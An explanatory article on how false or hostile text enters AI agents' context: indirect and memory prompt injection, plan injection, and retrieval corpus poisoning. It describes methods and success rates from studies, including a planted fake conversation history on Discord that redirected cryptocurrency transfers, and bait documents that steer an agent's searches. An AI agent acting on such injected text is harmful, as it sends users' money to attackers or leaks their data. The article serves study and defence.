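# Context manipulation, cross-context contamination and early errors in retrieval-augmented and tool-using AI agents

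## How text enters an agent's context

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and uses the model's output to trigger actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying a bill. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The model gets its general knowledge from training, but details specific to the task, such as who is asking, what the email says or what happened a minute ago, have to be in the text it receives. Engineers call that text the context. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) included when sampling from the model.

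An agent acts on whatever text is in its context, so false or hostile text there can lead to a wrong action. An attacker may plant such text, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page (indirect prompt injection). The agent may also produce it by making a mistake at an early step and reading it back later. Agents also store notes and send each other messages, so text from one context can reappear in another, weeks later or while the agent is working for someone else.

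The context has a maximum size, called the context window. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) notes that the window covers input and output together. Anthropic gives a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, which is fair except that the model retains nothing between calls. A chat seems continuous to its user because software such as Codex resends the whole conversation with every request.

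### One sequence for instructions and data

Suppose Dana, who runs the office of a small firm, tells an AI agent, "Please pay the invoice Harrow Paper sent this week." The agent's context already holds the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool, and it will soon also hold an email from Harrow Paper. Dana sees the instructions, the tool descriptions, her request and the email as quite different things, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens.

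Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, spell out what happens to that row. An embedding function first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The word "pay" gets the same vector whether Dana typed it or Harrow Paper did, and no label of origin goes with it. The model then mixes information between positions by attention. At a position $c$ where the model is about to produce a decision, such as a tool call, the mixing step is a weighted sum:

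$$\tilde h_c=\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j$$

$T$ is the set of positions holding trusted text, and $U$ is the set holding untrusted text. The vector at position $j$ is $h_j$, $W_V$ is a matrix learned in training, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight given to position $j$. The two sums add up to a single vector, so the request and the email both contribute to it.

Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no model built this way can by itself guarantee perfect protection against prompt injection. Their argument relies on an overlap between the vectors for trusted and untrusted text. This overlap is plain in the raw word vectors, but they assume it without deriving it for the deeper layers, where position and surrounding text have already altered the vectors. Without that assumption, a narrower claim still holds. The architecture does not itself separate trusted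 from untrusted text, so any separation must come from training or from software outside the model. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (October 2026) still starts from the same description of current models.

Developers try to distinguish different kinds of text by wrapping each stretch in role tags, special tokens for "system", "user", "tool" and so on, and training models to weigh the roles differently. In the OpenAI interface that Codex uses, the order of priority is system, developer, user, assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a tool tag is meant to mark outside content that the model should take in but never obey.

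They also measured the effect of the tags by training small classifiers on a model's internal activations. The training data was identical web text inside different role tags, so the classifiers could only pick up the effect of the tags. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the passages of model reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. So the style of the passages was enough for them to register as reasoning, and the wrong tag made no visible difference. One conversation is thin evidence, though Ye and colleagues report a similar result across several models for user-style text inside tool tags.

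Older software had a related problem, in which attackers slipped database commands, written in a language called SQL, into web forms. Parameterised queries largely solved it by guaranteeing that the database engine treats a form entry as data, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, because underneath there is "only ever 'next token'". Role labels and delimiters are still worth using, but they do not create a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

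### One retrieval query, step by step

Dana's assistant needs the supplier's details, which are somewhere in a shared folder of contracts, forms and policies. The folder is too large to paste into the context, so the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique from 2020, to fetch only the parts that look relevant.

Software cuts every document into chunks in advance, either at a fixed length or at paragraph breaks. Short chunks isolate a single fact but can omit the sentence that qualifies it, while long chunks keep that sentence but include irrelevant text. A second, smaller model turns each chunk $i$ into a vector $v_i$, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the chunks and their vectors.

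When the assistant searches for "Harrow Paper bank details and payment terms", the same small model turns the query into a vector $q$. The database scores the chunks, commonly by the dot product $q \cdot v_i$, and returns the $k$ highest-scoring ones, where the developer chooses $k$. If $k$ is four, software places those four chunks in the context before the question, and the language model writes its answer from the combined text.

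The score measures similarity of meaning, not whether a chunk is true, current or from a reliable author. A form with Harrow Paper's old account number may score just as well as the form that replaced it. Dana didn't write any of this text. Harrow Paper filled in the supplier form, its lawyers may have drafted the contract, and colleagues added notes. If the folder also includes saved web pages, anyone with a website could have written some of the text.

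Many applications run this search once, before the model produces anything. Anthropic's guide describes a shift towards fetching "just in time", in which the agent holds file paths, links or stored queries and uses tools to load the contents as it needs them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads instruction files into the context at the start and searches for anything else it needs during the task.

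### The tool loop

A language model can only produce text. To act, it writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. Bolin describes how this works in Codex. The software sends the prompt to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message to the user instead. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

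For Dana's invoice the loop might run as follows.

| What the model writes | What the software appends | Who could have written the appended text |
|---|---|---|
| A call to search the inbox for "Harrow Paper" | An email with an invoice for £1,840 and an account number | Anyone who can send the firm an email |
| A call to look up the supplier | Four chunks from the shared folder | The supplier, colleagues, the author of any document saved there |
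| A call to the payment tool with an amount, an account number and a reference | A confirmation with the payee's name | The payment company, and whoever registered the payee's name |
| A message telling Dana that the payment has gone through | Nothing until she replies | |

By the third call, the context holds two account numbers, one from the email and one from the shared folder. Nothing in the loop determines which one the model copies into the payment. A developer can add a check, but it would be a separate piece of software.

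Outside text can enter the context even before the first tool call. Every tool has a name and a description, which the software puts into the prompt so that the model can produce a valid call. OpenAI writes the descriptions of Codex's own tools. Users can connect others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and the operator of an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools. Bolin mentions that such a server can change its list of tools during a conversation.

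The model's own output also enters the context. Codex appends each tool call, and the reasoning before it, to the prompt for the next step. If the model misreads the invoice and writes £1,480, that figure stays in the context alongside the correct one.

### The context as a formula

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, give a compact notation for all this. They studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media, but the notation fits Dana's assistant equally well. At step $t$ the context is

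$$c_t=(p_t,\,d_t,\,k,\,h_t)$$

where $p_t$ stands for the prompts users have typed, $d_t$ for external data such as database results and replies from other services, $k$ for fixed knowledge that stays the same from step to step, and $h_t$ for the stored history of interactions. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given $c_t$, and the agent takes the most probable one, $a_t$. (That is a simplification. Real systems often pick with some randomness, so one context can lead to different actions on different runs.) The action then changes the context:

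$$c_{t+1}=\mathcal{F}(c_t,a_t)$$

The update rule $\mathcal{F}$ takes the old context and the action and produces the next context. When the assistant searches the inbox, $a_t$ is the search and the email appears in $d_{t+1}$. Whatever the agent has just written is added to the history.

Dana fully controls only one of the four parts. The developer wrote most of $k$, outsiders wrote much of $d_t$, and $h_t$ contains some text from everyone, because an email that the assistant quotes in a reply becomes part of the history. The commas in the formula separate the parts for the programmer, but the model receives them as one sequence.

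### What outlasts the context

A session is one run of an agent that starts with a fresh context. Without long-term memory, the assistant that paid Harrow Paper on Monday would start Tuesday's session with no record of the payment. An agent with long-term memory writes text to storage outside its context, and the agent or other software later loads some of it back.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world ("Harrow Paper expects payment within 30 days"). Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out ("the May payment bounced for lack of a reference; adding one fixed it"). Procedural memory stores steps to follow ("find the invoice, compare it with the supplier record, pay, file the receipt"), and the paper rates it the most consequential because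 it directly governs what the agent does. The paper credits this scheme to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), but that survey divides memory into factual, experiential and working memory, where working memory is the agent's workspace during a single task.

Memory and RAG both fetch stored text, but according to Hu and colleagues, the agent keeps building and revising its memory itself. It extracts information worth keeping, merges it with older entries or deletes those entries, and retrieves a selection when a new task seems to need it. An entry can therefore be in the agent's words even though its content came from outside. The assistant may have taken the 30-day term from Harrow Paper's email and saved it because Dana asked it to or because its standing instructions favour saving useful facts.

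Another difficulty is that long sessions fill up the context. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) presents a demonstration agent that reads eight research reviews of about 41,000 tokens each, or about 329,000 in total. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the context and the session continues from the summary. *Context engineering* also describes an Anthropic service that does this by default at 150,000 tokens. After compaction, Claude Code keeps the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

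Compaction loses detail by design. It also removes the boundaries between sources, because it merges user messages, model output, tool calls, tool results and even earlier summaries into one new text. If Harrow Paper's account number came from an email, a reader could see that in the log before compaction, but the summary may give only the number. Dash and colleagues found that the prompts used to request these summaries typically don't require trusted and untrusted sources to be kept apart. A less drastic alternative is to clear old tool results but keep the record of each call, so that the agent can fetch the material again.

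Subagents also save space. The main agent gives part of the job to a second agent, which starts with a clean context and returns a short report. A subagent might use tens of thousands of tokens to read a year of correspondence with Harrow Paper, then return only a summary. Anthropic puts such summaries at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The correspondence stays out of the main context, but the supplier's claims can still enter it through the report, reworded by the subagent.

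A new session therefore rarely starts with an empty context. Anthropic says that before the user types anything, Claude Code loads instruction files, automatically saved memory, the names of MCP tools and descriptions of stored skills.

### The boundaries people expect

Dana would probably assume that four boundaries hold. The first is between sessions, so something odd in Monday's email should not affect a payment on Friday unless she asked the assistant to remember it. The second is between users, so what a colleague or a stranger tells the assistant should stay out of her work. Patlan and colleagues describe ElizaOS as having no such boundary in its memory, because all connected applications share it. A message from one person on Discord can therefore be in the context when the agent answers somebody else on X.

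She would also expect tasks to stay separate, so that a job application the assistant read in the morning doesn't affect which invoices it pays in the afternoon. She would expect a subagent to pass on its findings without passing on instructions from the letters it read. Meeting each of these expectations depends on the software that selects text for the next context, because the model will process whatever that software loads.

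## What context manipulation is

An attacker who wants Dana's assistant to pay the wrong account doesn't have to break into her bank or tamper with the model. Changing the text that the model receives can be enough. Patlan and colleagues, who devised the notation $c_t=(p_t,d_t,k,h_t)$, named this context manipulation in March 2025. In their definition, the attacker inserts some text $\delta$ into the context:

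$$c^*=c_t\oplus\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\beta$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for inserting text into one or more of the four parts, and $\beta$ caps the size of the insertion. The attacker wants an action $a^*$ outside $A^l(c_t)$, the set of actions legitimate given the original context. The attack works if $P(a^*\mid c^*)$, the probability the model assigns to that action, becomes high.

The cap is hard to take literally because text has no natural measure of size. One changed digit in an account number can do more damage than a page of padding. More importantly, the definition doesn't explain how to find the set of legitimate actions. Paying "Harrow Paper's new account" is legitimate only if the account really belongs to Harrow Paper. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Patlan and colleagues instead put the condition in words, saying that the attacker's chosen action "would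 be unlikely under a clean context".

### Three places to insert text

| Case | Altered context | What it could look like for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | $(p_t\oplus\delta_p,\;d_t,\;k,\;h_t)$ | Someone types a hostile request into the assistant's chat window |
| Indirect prompt injection | $(p_t,\;d_t\oplus\delta_d,\;k,\;h_t)$ | An email contains instructions addressed to the assistant |
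| Memory injection | $(p_t,\;d_t,\;k,\;h_t\oplus\delta_h)$ | The stored history contains a payment rule that Dana never set |

An attacker can carry out memory injection directly, by getting write access to the database that holds the history. The indirect route needs no such access. The attacker uses a prompt injection in an earlier round to make the agent save hostile text, which gives

$$c^*=(p_t,\;d_t,\;k,\;h_{t-1}\oplus c^*_{t-1})$$

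The history includes a context that the attacker had already altered. The formula goes back one step, but the attacker could have made the change weeks earlier. None of the three cases alters $k$, the fixed knowledge, although the general definition would allow it.

The middle row of the table is the oldest category that involves outside text. People had been writing about prompt injection since 2022, but they mostly assumed the attacker was the chatbot's user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered hostile text from somebody else in *Not what you've signed up for*, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They showed that an attacker could affect Bing Chat without touching the user's machine, by putting invisible text on a web page that the user opened with the chat sidebar enabled. They also described sending the text by email, planting it in code repositories and tricking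 users into pasting it themselves.

Jailbreaking overlaps with the first row. A jailbreak is an attempt, usually by the user, to get a model to break its safety rules. Context manipulation often involves no forbidden act, since paying an invoice is an ordinary thing for Dana's assistant to do. Unlike context manipulation, poisoning training data alters the model, so even a clean context can produce a bad action. Ordinary misinformation may not target an agent. A false rumour about Harrow Paper becomes context manipulation when someone places it where an agent will read it, in order to get that agent to take a particular action.

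### Getting ElizaOS to pay

Patlan and colleagues tried these attacks on ElizaOS, the cryptocurrency agent framework. They connected an agent to an account on X and gave it a wallet on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network where the coins have no value. Then they replied to one of its posts, asking it to send 0.001 ETH to "my other account", and it did. They repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, and the agent sent them real funds.

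ElizaOS kept the wallet's private key away from the model, in a separate plugin that made the transfers. This kept the key from leaking but didn't protect the money, because the model still controlled when the plugin ran.

The researchers stopped the attack with a simple defence: they wrapped text from X in tags marking it as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside them. But the defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel. ElizaOS loads past transactions back into the context, so a malicious request to send money resembled the earlier transfer. No prompt-based defence they tried on X blocked the request in that situation.

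So they planted a false conversation history. On Discord, they sent the agent a message formatted like its stored conversation log. It contained a fake order from an administrator to send all transfers to one address, along with invented replies in which the agent agreed. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered it, and ElizaOS saved the whole message in the memory shared by all its applications. Later, a user on X asked the agent to send 0.001 ETH to a certain address, and the agent sent the money to the address planted on Discord instead.

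That second payment was on the test network, so the experiment with real money was separate from the one across platforms. Both experiments are demonstrations and don't measure a success rate. The agent's public reply named the wrong address and insisted that it was the right one, so an attentive user could have noticed the redirected payment, but blockchain payments are irreversible.

The researchers also tested direct memory injection on a plugin for the Cosmos blockchain. They wrote an instruction into the agent's database to redirect future transfers to their own address, and a test payment went there. An attacker would first need access to the database. In a plain-language account of the research, Princeton University extends the concern to any agent that controls a credit card or a PayPal account.

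### CrAIBench

To measure how often attacks succeed, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks based on AgentDojo, an existing framework for testing agents against prompt injection. CrAIBench has 166 tasks and 685 attacks, though it is usually described as having "150+ tasks and 500+ attack cases". The tasks cover basic blockchain operations, trading, voting and digital collectibles. Most take several steps, such as checking a price and then placing an order. An attack counts as successful if the agent fulfils the attacker's specific goal, which software checks from the state of the simulated accounts.

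The researchers gave four models the same core attack text by two routes. For prompt injection, they put it in tool results, inside a note addressed to the model by name and signed with the user's name, the format that had worked best in AgentDojo's own tests. For memory injection, they put it under a neutral line saying that the system had retrieved a summary of past plans. They also tested three sets of developer instructions: a default prompt with no special warnings, a "secure" prompt that added warnings about risky text in memory and tool results, and a "confirmation" prompt that required the user's approval before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data.

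Trading supplied 390 of the 564 attacks on multi-step tasks. The success rates there were:

| Model | Route | Default | Secure | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Prompt injection | 58.5% | 55.1% | 11.3% |
| | Memory injection | 94.6% | 93.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection | 75.1% | 21.9% | 4.1% |
| | Memory injection | 96.2% | 74.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Prompt injection | 75.1% | 11.6% | 10.8% |
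| | Memory injection | 78.7% | 63.6% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Prompt injection | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| | Memory injection | 73.9% | 56.9% | 35.9% |

Memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.7 across all three areas and all three prompts, while prompt injection almost never did. The opposite was true for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on basic blockchain operations with the default prompt, where prompt injection succeeded 90% of the time and memory injection 78%.

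The results in the confirmation column look better than they are, because an agent that completes few tasks is also hard to exploit. Without any attack, GPT-4o completed 68 of the 78 trading tasks under the default prompt but only 11 under the confirmation prompt.

Patlan and colleagues conclude that models trust their own history more than outside text. That may be right, but the experiment also changed other things. In a sample log they published, the false memory arrives in a message with the user's role tag, while prompt injections arrive in tool results, which developers train models to rank below user messages. The wrapper text around the instructions also differs. The prompt injection is labeled as an important message from the user, a well-known attack pattern that Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have learned to spot. A cleaner test would put identical text, including the wrapper, in both places.

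The benchmark also puts the false memory entry straight into the prompt, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would save such an entry or retrieve it later. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

For the conference version, the researchers ran three off-the-shelf detectors in front of GPT-4o. The best, Meta's PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the malicious memories. The researchers suspect that these detectors look for commands, whereas a planted memory reads like a record of a request the agent has handled.

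Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of 121 attacks from 85.1% to 1.7%, while a security prompt alone cut it only to 55.4%. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than it had before fine-tuning. These were single-step tasks, and the attacks were of the same general kind as the training examples. We can't tell from these results how the model would hold up against an attacker who studied it and changed tactics.

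### Altering the plan

Some agents keep no history between sessions, which would seem to rule out memory injection. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, found another target in Agent-E, an agent that browses the web. One model in Agent-E writes a plan, a second model carries out the steps in the browser, and the planner reviews progress after each step. The plan $P_i$ for session $i$ is therefore one more stored part of the context, and an attacker who can edit it produces

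$$c^*=(p_i,\;d_{i,t},\;k,\;h_{i,t},\;P_i\oplus\delta_P)$$

They call this plan injection. Its success depended heavily on how well the added step fitted the task. Agent-E never leaked private data when the step was unrelated to the user's request, but it did in 35.6% of attempts when the step was on the same subject, and in 53.3% when the researchers added a plausible link between the request and the leak. For example, if a user asked for a recipe, the altered plan might go on to look for nearby restaurants serving the dish, which gives the agent a reason to look up the user's address.

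The type of question mattered too. With on-topic additions, the researchers could get the agent to give an opinion they had chosen 94.7% of the time, but to state a falsehood they had chosen only 18.7% of the time. One of the chosen opinions was that Rebecca Black's "Friday" is the most influential tech product.

They also compared Agent-E with Browser-use, which has no separate planner, on 45 browsing tasks where the attacker wanted the user's name, address and date of birth. Without defences, prompt injection and altered context each succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. Warnings and data tags made prompt injection much less successful, but the linked additions to Agent-E's plan still succeeded 46% of the time, and those to Browser-use's memory 63%. Having a planner check each step against the request helps, but apparently not enough to stop these attacks.

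The paper describes its attacker as restricted because the attacker can't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. But it also assumes the attacker can write to the agent's working plan, which is a lot of access. The researchers point to insecure storage on users' devices, third-party cloud services and hostile browser extensions as ways to get it.

### Cases that strain the definition

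Suppose Dana's assistant receives an email falsely stating that the head of finance has already approved a refund. The email contains no instruction, but it still fits the definition, which is based on how inserted text affects the agent's actions, not on its grammar. Many defences miss such emails because they look for instructions hidden in data.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of emails, each pair differing in one clause. One email claimed an authority that the user hadn't given, for instance that company policy had pre-authorised the assistant to reply, and the other just said that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, the detector family that did best against false memories, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing. This is unsurprising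 because the detectors saw only the email, and nothing in an email can show what the user authorised.

The same experiment gives much weaker evidence that false claims change what an agent does. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied without permission to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so it would have sent most of these replies without the false claim.

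Context manipulation is harder to define when the documents are genuine. Harrow Paper might have sent a letter three years ago giving the number of a bank account that it has since closed and a fraudster now controls. If the fraudster gets that letter to the top of the assistant's search results, the payment goes to the wrong account even though every word in the context is authentic. The symbol $\oplus$ fits this attack poorly because it describes inserting malicious content, while the attacker has only changed which genuine text the agent sees. Hiding the newer letter would be even harder to write as an insertion. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a broader list of manipulations for memory, which includes overwriting correct entries and making misleading ones more prominent. A workable definition has to include selection and removal as well as insertion.

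Dana would also lose the money if there were no fraudster and the assistant retrieved the old letter from the folder by chance. This would be contamination but not context manipulation, because nobody tampered with anything or aimed for an $a^*$. The model may still receive exactly the same tokens as in the previous case, and then a detector that reads only the context could not tell the attack from the accident.

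### Is it a separate vulnerability?

The argument that memory injection deserves its own category has four premises:

1. An agent's actions depend on stored text as well as on what it reads in the current session.
2. An attacker can change the stored text without touching anything that the victim types or the agent reads in that later session.
3. The harm can come long after the hostile message, in a session where that message is no longer present.
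4. Defences that work against prompt injection fail against corrupted memory.

The ElizaOS experiment supports the first three premises. The fourth rests mainly on CrAIBench and the web-agent tests, and the differences in role and wording make the CrAIBench comparison less clear than it looks. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* relies on the third premise alone. It distinguishes memory manipulation from ordinary prompt injection because its effects can persist across sessions.

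The objection is that context manipulation is just prompt injection with more steps. Greshake and colleagues already described, in 2023, attackers who make an injection last by copying it into memory, and injections that spread through memory shared between applications. The indirect route starts with a prompt injection by definition, while the direct route starts with a database break-in, a long-standing problem with established remedies. Either way, the stored text ends up in the same sequence of tokens as the rest of the model's input. *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested attacks through the files that agents keep between sessions, treats them as prompt injection.

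The objection seems right about the cause, since Patlan and colleagues themselves present memory injection as an extension of earlier attacks. But the longer route changes where a defender can step in, because hostile text now has to get past a decision to save it and a later decision to load it.

Whether context manipulation is a wider category than prompt injection depends on whether prompt injection has to involve an instruction. If it does, the false refund approval is context manipulation but not prompt injection. Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, now argues alongside Bagdasarian for dropping that requirement. They borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it may be shared. They apply the same test to actions. A forged message from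 Dana gives a false sender, and a made-up approval gives false terms. On this view, prompt injection means making a wrong action look appropriate, so the two terms cover nearly the same attacks.

Memory needs its own checks when the agent writes and reads it, and ideally a record of where each entry came from. The defence that the narrow view suggests, having the model refuse hostile instructions when it first reads them, doesn't always keep those instructions out of memory. *Bad Memory* found that models that refused to carry out an instruction sometimes left it in the stored files, where a later session or a weaker model could pick it up. Deleting the original email wouldn't remove the stored copy.

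Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text can make it less likely to report attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, on about 4,300 emails containing attacks written by people. Neither model sent any of the emails the attackers wanted. But when asked to report suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

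Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. For any rule, an attacker can invent a fact that would make the action acceptable if it were true, and an agent that rejects all such claims will reject the true ones too. The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claims. Dana's assistant could check by having software look up the refund in the approvals system. The check would then depend on the accuracy of that system, which is usually easier to protect than a mailbox.

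For payments, Patlan and colleagues similarly suggest a fixed list of approved addresses or a confirmation sent to the user's phone. The list would have blocked both the transfer to the stranger on X and the payment redirected from Discord, regardless of what the attacks are called. It would also hinder Dana whenever she needed to pay someone new, and it would fail against an attacker who could edit it.

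## Planted documents in retrieval

A false document in Dana's shared folder does nothing until a search picks it up. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned this into two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the planted text for the question the attacker has in mind. The generation condition is that the model, having read the text, gives the answer the attacker wants. In symbols:

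$$P\in \mathrm{Top}_k(Q;\,D\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R$$

$Q$ is the question, $R$ the attacker's answer and $P$ a planted text. $D$ holds the genuine texts, $\Gamma$ holds the planted ones, and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ is the set of $k$ texts that the search returns.

The generation condition tests the planted text with nothing else in the context. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that works alone will probably also work alongside others. This is an assumption about the model's behavior, which may differ when the context also contains the genuine supplier form with a different account number.

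The two conditions can conflict. A text that repeats the question would score well in the search but contain no answer, while a persuasive false article might be worded too differently from the question to rank highly. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to rank highly in the search and one to mislead the model. Neither part has to contain an instruction. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) call this corpus poisoning and reserve "prompt injection" for planted documents that carry commands.

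### Why a handful can be enough

Suppose the shared folder holds 40,000 chunks and the assistant retrieves five. A fraudster has managed to get three short notes into it, perhaps as email attachments that the firm files automatically. Dana asks which account Harrow Paper uses, and the search produces these (invented) scores:

| Rank | Chunk | Score | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted note A | 0.91 | Yes |
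| 2 | Planted note B | 0.89 | Yes |
| 3 | Genuine supplier form | 0.86 | Yes |
| 4 | Planted note C | 0.84 | Yes |
| 5 | Payment clause in the contract | 0.80 | Yes |
| 6 | Genuine reminder letter | 0.77 | No |

A planted chunk is retrieved if fewer than five other chunks outscore it. Chunks about parking permits and fire drills don't affect this, even if there are a million more of them. The planted notes make up 0.0075% of the folder but 60% of what the model reads, and they all give the same account number. More genuine documents about Harrow Paper's bank details would make the attack harder, but the firm may have only one or two.

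Zou and colleagues showed this at scale with Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. They planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave their chosen wrong answer to 97% of the target questions. They assumed the attacker could not see the collection or query the retrieval model or the language model, but knew each target question and needed a new set of texts for each one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later used only one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

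### Chunks and rerankers

These early experiments used a simpler pipeline than many working systems, which cut documents into chunks before the search and add a reranker afterwards. The reranker is a slower model that processes the question and each candidate chunk together, then keeps the best few. It tends to rank coherent chunks that contain an answer higher, so echoing the question is no longer enough to get a planted chunk selected.

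Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, ran PoisonedRAG through both kinds of pipeline, along with two later attacks called RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG. They counted an attack as successful if the response matched the attacker's answer. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the rates were:

| Attack | Search only | Chunking, search and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
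| RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| Nie and colleagues' own attack | 92.81% | 92.19% |

The collapse of PoisonedRAG was consistent. Across three sets of questions and six models, the fuller pipeline held it to between 12% and 17%.

Nie and colleagues attribute part of this to splitting documents into chunks. They compared each planted document's search score with that of its highest-scoring chunk. With chunks of 128 characters (about twenty words), the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept 32% of the original score. At 512 characters it kept roughly 70%, so splitting matters much less with longer chunks. The main comparison turned on chunking and reranking together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

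The last row of the table shows an attack that Nie and colleagues designed for the fuller pipeline, using passages that still made sense after cutting and that a reranker would rank highly. It succeeded between 89% and 96% of the time across the same questions and models. This attack is harder to carry out because it requires stand-in models similar to the victim's or access to the reranker's scores. When Nie and colleagues optimised their texts for search similarity alone, success fell to 14.2%, close to PoisonedRAG's rate. PoisonedRAG's fall to 13% therefore seems to be mostly because it was not designed for this pipeline.

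Reported success rates can also overstate how often an attack replaces the correct answer. In the search-only test, GPT-4o gave PoisonedRAG's answer 88.2% of the time, and the correct answer appeared in 32.6% of responses. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers. A careful reader would have noticed the conflict, but a payment tool that uses the first account number it receives would not detect it.

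### When one search shapes the next

A one-shot RAG system fixes its query before the model has read any retrieved text. A planted document can spoil the answer, but it can't change what the system looked for. An agent that searches repeatedly writes each new query after reading the earlier results:

$$q_{t+1}=\pi(q_0,\,R_1,\,\dots,\,R_t)$$

Here $q_0$ is the user's request, $R_t$ is the set of results from search $t$, and $\pi$ is the model choosing what to search for next. A planted text in $R_1$ can therefore change the next query, $q_2$, which determines $R_2$, and so on.

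Suppose Dana asks an assistant whether Harrow Paper is in financial trouble. The first search returns a planted page claiming that the company now trades as Harrowmere Supplies, so the assistant sensibly searches for that name. The fraudster who planted the page invented the name and owns nearly every page that mentions it. The second search therefore has hardly any genuine pages to return, although it was hard to get a false page into the results for the real company.

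Repeated searching also gives the agent a chance to recover. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *KidnapRAG* that older attacks often failed for this reason. One test question was whether two named plants were both orchids. When a planted document asserted a wrong answer, the agent noted the conflicting information and then looked up the second plant.

KidnapRAG gives documents different roles to prevent that recovery. "Bait" documents match the agent's early searches and direct it to an obscure topic where the attacker's pages have no competition. "Chain-link" documents give it reasons to continue and suggest the next search. A final document supplies the answer. In the orchid example, the bait claimed that one plant's name was invalid, and the agent started searching for a quotation by a person who doesn't exist and never returned to orchids.

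The bait doesn't contain the attacker's answer, so it would fail Zou and colleagues' generation condition. They describe both of their conditions as necessary, which is reasonable for texts designed to work independently, but a chain can succeed even though most of its documents would achieve nothing alone.

Choi and colleagues tested two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, each with two open models, on three sets of multi-step questions. ReAct is a general-purpose tool loop, and WebThinker is built for models trained to reason at length. They compared KidnapRAG with seven other attacks, using the same search optimisation for all of them. In the table, the figure after the slash is the best result among the five other attacks in their main comparison.

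| Agent and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% / 30% | 66% / 46% | 54% / 37% |
| ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B | 64% / 16% | 78% / 21% | 62% / 18% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% / 4% | 57% / 6% | 46% / 3% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% / 9% | 53% / 7% | 39% / 10% |

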